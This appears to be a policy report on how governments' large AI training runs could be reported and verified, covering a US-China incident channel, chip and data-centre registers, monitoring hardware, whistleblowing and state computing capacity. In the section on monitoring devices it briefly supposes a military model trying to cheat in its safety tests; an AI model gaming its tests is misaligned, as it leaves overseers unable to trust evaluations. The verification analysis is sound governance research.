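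The two governments have no such exchange, but an agreement they made in September 2026 could grow into one. American officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). After the summit, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share (the Greek outlet InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

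Unlike a declaration, an incident alert comes after something has gone wrong, so a government could take part in an alert channel for years without revealing a single successful training run. But if a military model caused the accident, the alert would reveal that the model existed, as a declaration would. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected alerts about incidents such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. The public statements don't make clear whether a government would have to send an alert if the agent belonged to its own army.

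Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts and probably assign technical staff to the channel. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A bilateral exchange of training declarations would have the same requirements, except that domestic reporting would have to cover ministries as well as companies.

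In November the United States and China talked about cooperating on AI but set up little to carry it out. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The details were still unsettled when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said that the United States opposed "globalist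 regulation" of it.

The meeting produced the understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but the evidence for it is largely Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both armed forces could comply fully without ever telling each other about a training run. These reports describe neither a formal session of the AI dialogue nor the opening of the incident channel.

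The choice of officials to lead the dialogue is another obstacle to declaring military runs this way. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng have led the work on it, and Bessent, as Treasury secretary, can't order the Pentagon to list its training runs. The two militaries hold separate talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and that another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters.

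The military talks might be a better place for a first exchange about military training runs, since the participants already answer to the defence ministries. But the talks are not moving quickly, and the two sides have yet to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents between their forces, partly because American officials disagree among themselves about it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

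## The case for registering chips and data centres, whoever owns them

Firm-based and state-based reporting both depend on somebody choosing to report a training run. A third approach would require every owner of advanced AI chips, whether a company, a university or an army, to register the chips and the buildings that house them. An army's chips would then be on record before it had trained anything, and nobody would have to decide whether a contractor or a ministry counts as the developer.

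### What a hardware register would contain

An entry might give a chip's serial number, type, owner and location. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose also registering data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines, and having inspectors visit a random selection of each. The first two columns of the table summarise their plan, and the third adds what could change when the owner is a state.

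| What owners register | What inspectors check | What can change when the owner is a state |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | The registered owner still has it, and it isn't part of a large unregistered cluster | The chip may be on a base that inspectors can't enter |
| Data centre | It contains no unregistered clusters | The building's existence may be secret |
| Chip factory | It isn't making unregistered AI chips | The state can supply itself, with no sale or import to record |
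| Chip-making machine | It is on the registered production line | The state may control both the machine and the records about it |

The register would begin with a census based on chip makers' records. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find most chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of them in a limited number of large data centres. They also write that it would be difficult to prove that no secret government data centre exists, partly because a government can press companies to falsify their records.

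All five kinds of government run considered earlier would use chips that belong on the register. In case C, the contractor might train the model on its own chips, the ministry's or rented ones, but the chips would have an entry whichever it used. In case E, nationalising a company would change only the owner's name in the register. If a ministry rented chips abroad, the host country would register them, although the entry might not show who was renting them.

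The register doesn't settle whether the military is covered. An agreement could exempt chips that armed forces own, and the register would then miss case D just as a civilian-only registry would. Without an exemption, the army's own government would still register the army's chips. But registering chips has an advantage over declaring training runs, because someone else often has a record too. For example, a foreign manufacturer knows how many chips it sold.

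A complete register would be useful even if nobody checked what the chips were doing. If an army registered 50,000 H100s, the chips could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 useful operations in a year at the speed assumed earlier, enough for two runs the size of the hypothetical one. Other governments would then know that the army hadn't trained ten such models on its own chips that year, though not whether it had trained two or none.

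Owners may also find this information easier to disclose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that declaring who owns chips is less sensitive than declaring how they are used. In the system it describes, a declaration of use would contain the model itself and the training code, which a rival could exploit directly. A declaration of ownership would contain facts about data centres, which an enemy could use to choose targets, but the paper notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

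This argument fits a commercial laboratory better than an intelligence agency, which may treat the number of chips it has, or even the existence of a site, as secret. Still, the agency would disclose only its chip count and the site's address, and a rival with good satellites may already know the address.

### Checking what the chips did

Baker and colleagues prefer tracking chips to tracking electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space. A list of chips doesn't show which of them are training models, so the researchers would use compute accounting to find out. They would prefer owners to declare their chips' work through technology that keeps the details confidential. Their system covers work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months, so the hypothetical run is well within its scope.

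They divide the job into four checks. Suppose the armed force in case D has 150,000 registered chips, and other governments want to know whether it trained a large model between March and May.

- **Did the chips do what the army declares?** It may say that they were translating messages with a finished model when they were really training a new one.
- **Does the declared work follow the rules?** If the army admits to the run, inspectors might ask whether it carried out a required safety test. A registry that requires only reporting leaves little to check here.
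- **Does the declared work account for all the chips' time?** If the army declares enough work for only 50,000 chips, it has about 209 million chip-hours left to explain, roughly what the invented run needs.
- **Does the army have other chips that it never registered?** They could be in a secret data centre or scattered over many small sites.

A government that wants to hide a run need only defeat one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole system as about as reliable as its weakest part. A government could also do half the run in unexplained time at a registered data centre and half at a secret one, so that neither looked large enough to matter. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the limit for each check, perhaps to half the reporting threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would then investigate any gap above 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

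A registry of training runs doesn't need the complete system. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors enforcing a rule about training can leave other uses of the chips mostly unexamined, as long as they can reliably tell training from everything else. Power measurements may be enough for that. An army could then declare only its training runs, without disclosing other work such as translation.

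Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that could support these checks. Security features built into the AI chips could keep signed records of the chips' work. Devices attached to the network could sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Sensors outside the chips could measure things like power use, while trusted computers re-ran parts of the declared work. Whistleblower programmes could give staff a protected way to report violations. Interviews with staff could reveal inconsistencies with what their employer declared. National intelligence agencies could look for violations using spies, intercepted communications and cyber operations.

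Whistleblowing and interviews could start fairly soon because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

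External sensors can work with existing chips, but they measure a chip's activity only indirectly, which leaves a margin of error. In a country with many chips, even a small percentage error could hide a large training run. A million H100s, for example, provide about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million of those, or 0.8%, which is less than a 1% error in the country's accounts.

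Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also judge that states can't verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort, which somebody has to start and pay for. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. Their estimate already allows for difficult government users, because they assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that treaties may have to cover those uses.

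Even complete records of chips and data centres would show only that an army had probably trained a large model, not whether the model is safe. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that arms control has no method for detecting an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance.

### Monitoring devices in military data centres

Aarne and Petrie propose a device that could confirm what happened in a secret data centre without letting inspectors see the work. The device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a small processor that sits with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and produces statements about the chip's activity that outsiders can verify. Aarne and Petrie write that these devices could matter even more in government or military data centres than in commercial ones. The data centre could stay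 disconnected from outside networks, and only a short, verifiable statement of compliance would leave it.

In case D, the processors would record the training as it happened and add up the operations. The army could then release a signed statement that its two data centres had carried out one run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP between March and May, and no other run above the threshold. The code, data and model would stay inside the data centres. An ordinary state declaration could contain the same facts, but other countries would have only the government's word for them.

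The records could also make warnings more believable. Suppose a military model tried to cheat in its safety tests and the government warned its rivals. The rivals might suspect a trick to slow them down, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that a verifiable record would help ease this suspicion. Warnings sent through an incident channel like the one the United States and China agreed to set up would face the same problem.

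For this to work, both sides have to trust the device. The army will worry that a foreign processor could spy on it or disable its chips, and foreign governments will worry that the army has tampered with the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed.

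They would also examine about one finished device in every 1,000. They calculate a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered device if 1,000 were slipped into production, assuming the examiners recognise any tampered device they look at. By the same formula, 1 − 0.999^n for n tampered devices, the chance is about 10% for 100 devices and 95% for 3,000. These figures apply to sabotage during manufacturing and can't be used as the odds of finding a secret data centre.

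Devices in some data centres can't show what happens in others. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government could install them at its official laboratory and train a second model on ordinary chips elsewhere. Fitting them to every new AI chip would reduce this problem over time, but many older chips would remain in use.

A stricter version of the device would block forbidden work, or stop the chip unless an outside authority regularly renewed its licence. This would make smuggled chips much less useful. But a defence ministry is unlikely to buy chips that a foreign official could switch off during a war, so the version that only keeps records seems more realistic for military sites.

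Even short reports can reveal more than a government intends. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and a joint body compares records of chip use with chip inventories. He warns that a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could learn more by combining the reports with satellite images and hiring data, and could analyse them again years later with better AI.

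The same group of chips may also serve researchers, companies, spies and soldiers, so checking it could reveal which sites do national-security work. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate proof of compliance from other information, and to let the inspected side check what information leaves. He says it is conjecture whether this can work against a rival state. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This could make inspection easier, because inspectors could visit a training centre without passing, for example, an intelligence archive.

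### Whether anyone would find a hidden government run

Monitoring devices don't help if the government trains its model in an unregistered data centre. Other states would then have to find the site themselves. Wasil, Reed and colleagues review ten ways to detect secret training or secret data centres in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), and warn that none is foolproof. Several work less well when the owner is a state.

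Satellites can help find data centres. Commercial ones can show details less than a metre across, including specialised cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat that chips give off. A fence and armed guards would look suspicious around a company's large, heavily cooled building, but analysts can learn very little from them at a military site, because armed forces already guard many buildings. A state can also hide a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of facility.

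Even when analysts identify a military data centre, they can't tell from a picture whether its chips are training a model. Harack and colleagues therefore see only a limited role for methods that states use without each other's cooperation. Such methods can show roughly what a country has invested in chips and power, but can't reliably show what it computes.

Power use is another clue. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 100,000 chips in the invented run would need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Wasil and colleagues suggest that analysts could roughly estimate a data centre's FLOP from its energy use, although this may catch only large violations. A company usually buys its electricity from a utility that keeps records, but a state may own the utility, classify the records or generate the power on a military base.

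A government could also use fewer chips over a longer period. About 8,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a year, drawing less than 6 megawatts. A site that small is much harder to distinguish from ordinary industrial sites.

Chip sales leave records that are harder for a government to control, at least while it buys its chips abroad, because it can't easily alter what a foreign seller has recorded. Customs data might show that a country had imported far more chips than its registered data centres contain, and banks could flag unusually large purchases. A secret budget can still keep the purchase out of the government's public accounts, and its own banks and customs officers have to obey its laws.

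When a state makes its own chips, there is no such seller. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacturing as a way around customs analysis. Only a few countries can make advanced chips, so this problem mostly concerns the states that other governments would most want to check. Inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor space and the number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. But the government that wants the secret chips would decide whether to let the inspectors in.

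Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might also let some of its registered chips "go missing", move them to a secret data centre and blame ordinary losses. If a country with a million H100s lost 1% of them, the missing 10,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. The excuse works only if chips often go missing for innocent reasons, so the register would need to keep normal losses well below 1%.

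Random inspections are good at finding missing chips. If 1% of a country's registered chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This only holds if inspectors can ask to see any chip on the register. If the army can keep a base out of the sample, it can claim that the missing chips are there. Managed access to the base would help, but the army would have to agree to it.

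Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That inference is weaker for a military site, because an army has legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out. A refusal would be stronger evidence if the agreement already specified what inspectors could see, because the army could no longer object that the request went too far.

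### Whistleblowers and secrecy laws

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a secret run. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing is, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A state can give a secret project to a small group of carefully vetted people and watch them closely.

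Suppose 500 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is over 99%. With only 50 people, it falls to about 40%. If vetting and the fear of prison also reduce each person's chance to 0.1%, it falls to about 5%. Members of a close military unit probably don't decide independently, so the real chance could be even lower. As AI takes over more of the research, such projects may also need fewer people.

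Secrecy laws make reporting an undeclared training run riskier for government staff than for company employees. A company employee may lose a job or face a lawsuit, but an intelligence officer may go to prison, and the government that hid the run also controls the prosecutors. Baker and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers financial rewards and asylum, but money alone is unlikely to persuade someone who faces a long sentence, and asylum helps only those who can leave the country.

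A government that joined the agreement would therefore have to change its secrecy law so that staff could lawfully tell inspectors a few specified facts. Baker and colleagues would have both sides agree on those facts in advance, and would bar staff from handing over models, data or code outside a confidential system. For an intelligence agency, the permitted facts might be only whether a run took place, where, and roughly how large it was. A government could accept this narrow exception much more easily than the draft treaty's broad protection for officials who report violations.

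Staff would also need a safe place to talk, because a state can watch their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a long conversation wouldn't expose anyone. Employees could privately read what their employer had declared about their work and tell the inspectors whether it was true.

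This could work well for a military project that the government had declared incorrectly. If the government hadn't declared the project at all, it would not send the staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use publications and social media to work out who is missing, but people in secret programmes often aren't allowed to publish or post about their work.

People outside the secret group may be more useful sources. A site with thousands of chips needs builders, electricians and suppliers of cooling equipment. Even if they don't know what the chips are for, some could report that an unregistered data centre exists. Foreign intelligence agencies could look for the researchers instead. Aarne and Petrie suggest watching for AI specialists whose behaviour suddenly changes in ways that could mean they have joined a secret project.

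Countries without strong intelligence services would have to rely on others for this. Baker and colleagues suggest that a smaller country could trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States, since each has an interest in catching the other. But an agency may withhold its evidence to protect a source, leaving other countries to decide whether to believe an accusation they can't check.

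### How much certainty would be enough

These methods would work much better on large runs than on small ones. To hide a run like the hypothetical one, a government would have to conceal 100,000 chips, their power supply and many suppliers for at least three months, and several methods would have a chance of detecting it. A run just above the threshold, on 8,000 chips, would leave much weaker traces, and a state that made its own chips could avoid leaving some of them.

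Daley points out that catching a run after the state has trained and copied the model gives its rivals information but no warning. A chip register could also warn them earlier than a search for the run itself, because other governments might notice missing or unexplained chips while the secret data centre was still under construction.

No combination of these methods can guarantee that a government has no secret data centre, so states would have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley compares this with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk. The two sides could not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI agreement could exploit the same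 uncertainty by demanding proof that no state could provide.

Governments would also need a plan for unclear evidence, such as a building that gives off heat nobody can explain. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions, then moving to a closer investigation and more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigate. Complying would be expensive for a company, and an army that uses the same chips for air defence or intelligence would probably refuse.

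## How much large-scale training governments do

The gap in a firm-based registry matters only if governments conduct training runs above the reporting threshold, or soon will. Nobody publishes a count of such runs, but public data cover who owns AI chips, how large the known state models are, and what government supercomputers could train.

### Who owns the computing power

Governments once owned most of the largest AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 systems that started work between 2019 and early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Companies owned about 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest belonged to mixed projects, including private ones that got more than a quarter of their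 money from a government.

In June 2023 the fastest machine in the dataset was still Frontier, at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and is nearly 14 times as fast. Colossus cost about $7 billion and Frontier about $600 million. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the data, public computing grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over these years, and private computing by a factor of 2.7. The public category includes universities, so governments own less than 15% of the computing performance in the dataset.

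A second dataset, built mainly from chip sales, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% includes smaller cloud companies, xAI and Chinese companies, so it isn't a measure of government ownership.

Even a small share of the world's AI computing power could be enough for a government to do a very large training run. The American machines in the first dataset had the power of about 850,000 H100s in March 2025, roughly three-quarters of the dataset's total. Pilz and colleagues think they found only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the world total was probably between 6 and 11 million H100s. The hypothetical run of 3×10^26 FLOP would need 100,000 H100s for three months, or 1–2% of the world total.

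### Secret machines and rented ones

Pilz and colleagues found the supercomputers in their dataset through web searches, company announcements and the TOP500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest computers. These sources would miss any machine that nobody has announced. The researchers believe their dataset covers government systems much better than company ones, because governments are usually more open about their projects. If so, they may have overestimated the government share. But intelligence agencies are much less open than science ministries, and outsiders can't tell how much secret capacity is missing.

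Secretly owned chips are harder to leave out of sales data. If an intelligence agency bought 20,000 chips from Nvidia, Epoch AI's worldwide total would probably still include them, but under "Other" or a contractor's name. Smuggled chips may also be listed under the wrong owner. Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimate for China, but the sellers' revenue figures behind the worldwide total probably include them. Its "China" category covers companies based in China, whether or not the state owns them.

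Governments sometimes disclose a supercomputer but keep its work secret. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, is second in the TOP500 and is used mainly for classified simulations of nuclear weapons. Other governments can learn roughly how fast it is from the ranking, but not whether it has trained a language model.

Chip ownership data also don't show how much training governments do on rented chips, because Epoch AI attributes those chips to the cloud company that owns them. For example, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, trained its model Falcon 180B on about 4,000 chips rented from Amazon, which the data count as Amazon's.

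Companies can also use government supercomputers. Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge, is a partnership between the Energy Department and the chip maker AMD. About half of its computing time is available to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. A company may therefore train models in a government laboratory, so a registry would need to record who ordered the run as well as where the chips are.

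### The largest known models from state developers

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training data, anyone can estimate the compute used to train it by assuming six operations per parameter per token. The table gives such estimates for four models, based on their developers' figures.

| Model | Developer | Parameters × tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (2021) | Peng Cheng Laboratory, a Chinese state laboratory, with Huawei | 200 billion × about 40 billion | 5×10^22 |
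| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 180 billion × 3.5 trillion | 3.8×10^24 |
| TeleChat2-115B (2024) | China Telecom, a state-owned company | 115 billion × 10 trillion | 6.9×10^24 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre | 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 |

All four are below 10^25 FLOP, a figure EU law uses, and the largest would have to be more than 14 times bigger to reach 10^26. At the reporting threshold assumed so far, none would need an entry, so firm-based reporting would miss nothing here. At 10^24 FLOP, the example threshold in the civilian-only proposal by Trager and colleagues, three would need one. China Telecom would have to report its run because it is a company, but the Swiss and Abu Dhabi runs would need reporting only if the duty covered public bodies.

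These are only examples. State developers may have trained larger models since, and some publish too little for anyone to estimate the scale of their training. China is especially hard to assess because many laboratories there have some state backing, and it isn't always clear who paid for a model or directed the work.

The gap could also open fairly soon. If state training runs grew only as fast as public computing capacity, which grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, a successor to Apertus would reach 10^26 FLOP around 2030. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grow by a factor of four to five a year, and at that rate a successor would reach it by about mid-2027. Neither date is a forecast of what Switzerland will do, and a government that decided to spend much more could reach that scale in one step.

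### What government machines could train

The largest run a machine can manage depends on its number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed training actually achieves, and the time available. Suppose a government has 100,000 chips that can each perform 2×10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips when they calculate with 16-bit numbers. It trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and achieves 40% of the peak speed:

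100,000 × 2×10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 6×10^26 FLOP

That is six times the assumed threshold. The US government plans a machine of this size, but its current machines are smaller.

Lux, the newest of these computers, opened to scientific users in November 2026 as the first dedicated computer of the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* calculates from the published specifications that Lux has about 4,030 chips. Together they can perform 2×10^19 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Chips of this kind usually run at about half that speed with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process. Running Lux for 90 days at 40% of its maximum speed would then give about 3×10^25 FLOP with 16-bit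 numbers, or 6×10^25 with 8-bit numbers.

Even this assumes that the whole machine is used to train a single model. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node-hour is one hour on a group of eight chips, and half of them go to Genesis. If Genesis used its whole share for a year on one model, the total would be about 5×10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers and would just reach 10^26 with 8-bit numbers. In practice, Genesis divides its time among projects, and the ones AMD names involve designing fusion plants, developing materials and forecasting river flows.

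El Capitan is much more powerful. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives its theoretical peak as 2.7×10^18 operations a second with 64-bit numbers, the kind that scientific simulations use. By AMD's specifications, its chips are 16 times faster with 16-bit numbers, so the machine's peak for AI training is about 4.4×10^19 operations a second. At 40% of that peak, it could do a training run of 1.4×10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

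| Machine | Status | Peak speed (16-bit) | Possible run in 90 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Running | 1.0×10^19 | 3×10^25 FLOP |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | Running | 1.4×10^19 | 4.5×10^25 FLOP |
| El Capitan, Livermore | Running | 4.4×10^19 | 1.4×10^26 FLOP |
| Equinox, Argonne | Announced in 2025 for the first half of 2026 | 2×10^19 | 6×10^25 FLOP |
| 100,000-chip machine, Argonne | Planned | 2×10^20 | 6×10^26 FLOP |

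On paper, then, at least one existing government machine, El Capitan, could exceed the threshold. There is no public sign that anyone has used it this way. Three months of training would displace most of its weapons work, and a computer built for simulation may not reach 40% of its peak speed in training. But El Capitan belongs to the part of the government most likely to keep a training run secret. Jamison (2026) writes in *The Genesis Mission* that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, will focus on classified AI development within Genesis. A civilian science programme can therefore have a classified branch, and a registry would have to treat the civilian and classified work separately.

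The largest planned machine depends on private money. In October 2025 Nvidia announced two computers for the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, Equinox with 10,000 Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. Researchers would use them to train new frontier models for open science, according to AltEnergyMag's *NVIDIA and Oracle to Build US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer* (2025). Nvidia gave their combined speed as 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2×10^21 operations a second. That is 2×10^16 per chip, ten times the figure in the calculation above. According to HotHardware, Nvidia almost certainly measured this speed with very low-precision numbers, so using it in the formula would greatly overstate the size of the possible training run.

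Nine months later, Argonne was still asking companies how they might help to build and use a 100,000-chip centre. The centre would have the same size, site and chip supplier as Solstice, so it is probably the same project in a new form. Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. Companies that pay for the centre will presumably want to use it, so some of the largest runs there could be commercial.

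Genesis as a whole relies on companies in much the same way. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that these projects have attracted $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners. Some government-funded training may therefore happen on company-owned chips, and chip ownership data would not show it.

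China's state capacity is harder to estimate. The fastest computer in the TOP500 is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, with a measured speed of 2.2×10^18 operations a second. But the ranking measures speed with 64-bit numbers, so it is a poor guide to AI training. Pilz and colleagues compare Fugaku, a Japanese state supercomputer without AI chips, with Microsoft's Eagle. The two have similar ranking scores, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers. The list in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* shows no separate AI chips for LineShine, so it could be closer to Fugaku than to Eagle.

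The ranking has also contained few new Chinese machines in recent years. Pilz and colleagues write that China stopped submitting systems in 2022, after earlier announcements had often led to US sanctions. LineShine entered in June 2026, and China reported no other large system. A government that expects sanctions for disclosing a computer also has a good reason not to declare it to a registry.

Some future machines may have both public and private owners. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's table is a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI classes it as both public and private, and lists American companies and the Emirati firm G42 as its users. If a state fund pays for such a site and a foreign company trains on it, it will be hard to decide whether the training counts as government run.

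### Companies that train models for the military

Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon already uses commercial frontier models on classified systems. Most public information is about the use of finished models. The armed forces can give such a model secret documents to read while it answers a question, and this doesn't change the model or count as a training run.

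Training on classified data would be new. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on such data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, which company staff would see only rarely and with a security clearance. Officials wanted to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

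This is almost the same as case C, in which a private contractor trains a model for a defence ministry, except that here the company starts from a model it has already trained. It is not publicly known whether the work has begun. Vincent describes "military-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, in September, but doesn't say how the companies tuned them or what data they used.

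These runs would probably be small. To reach 10^26 FLOP with a one-trillion-parameter model, a company would need to train it on about 17 trillion tokens, more than the entire training set of Apertus. Training the same model on a secret archive of 100 billion tokens would take only 6×10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning can use much more computing, because the model has to produce many answers before it learns from them. Still, as with the ministry's post-trained model discussed earlier, a model would usually enter the registry only if its original training were counted too.

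Outsiders have trouble learning even the terms of such work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A lawsuit can bring out contracts after the fact, but that is of little use to a registry meant to receive reports before training starts.

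### Whether governments will take over the largest projects

The evidence so far suggests that few government runs, if any, now exceed 10^26 FLOP. That would change quickly if a government took over the leading companies. No government is known to have nationalised a frontier developer, so this part of the gap is conjecture.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) studies a scenario in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project under its direct control. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. She takes no position on how likely this scenario is and notes that experts disagree.

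One reason to expect governments to do large-scale training is AI's strategic importance. Earlier technologies of similar importance, such as nuclear weapons and spaceflight, had much more state involvement. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The recommendation isn't binding, but it shows that some people in Washington, not only AI researchers, support the idea.

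Security is another reason for a government takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models without government help. This is a good argument for government guards and counter-intelligence, but a weaker one for a takeover, since a state can protect a company without running it.

The US government may also have the legal means to concentrate frontier training in its own project. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. In theory, the president could direct so many AI chips to a government project that nobody else had enough for a frontier run, though the companies would remain private in name. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress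 or the courts.

However, companies have the chips, and a government would have to pay for them or seize them. The Energy Department wants investors to finance a single 100,000-chip centre, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to buy the industry. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, described the programme in February 2026 as a way to mobilise private capital and expertise. MeriTalk reports that the teams usually keep their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them.

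Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes", labelled the company a supply-chain risk and began moving classified work to competitors. By September 2026 about 90% of that work had moved, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, though the legal dispute continued. He told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading company changes so often. By that reasoning, merging all the developers into a single national project would also be a mistake.

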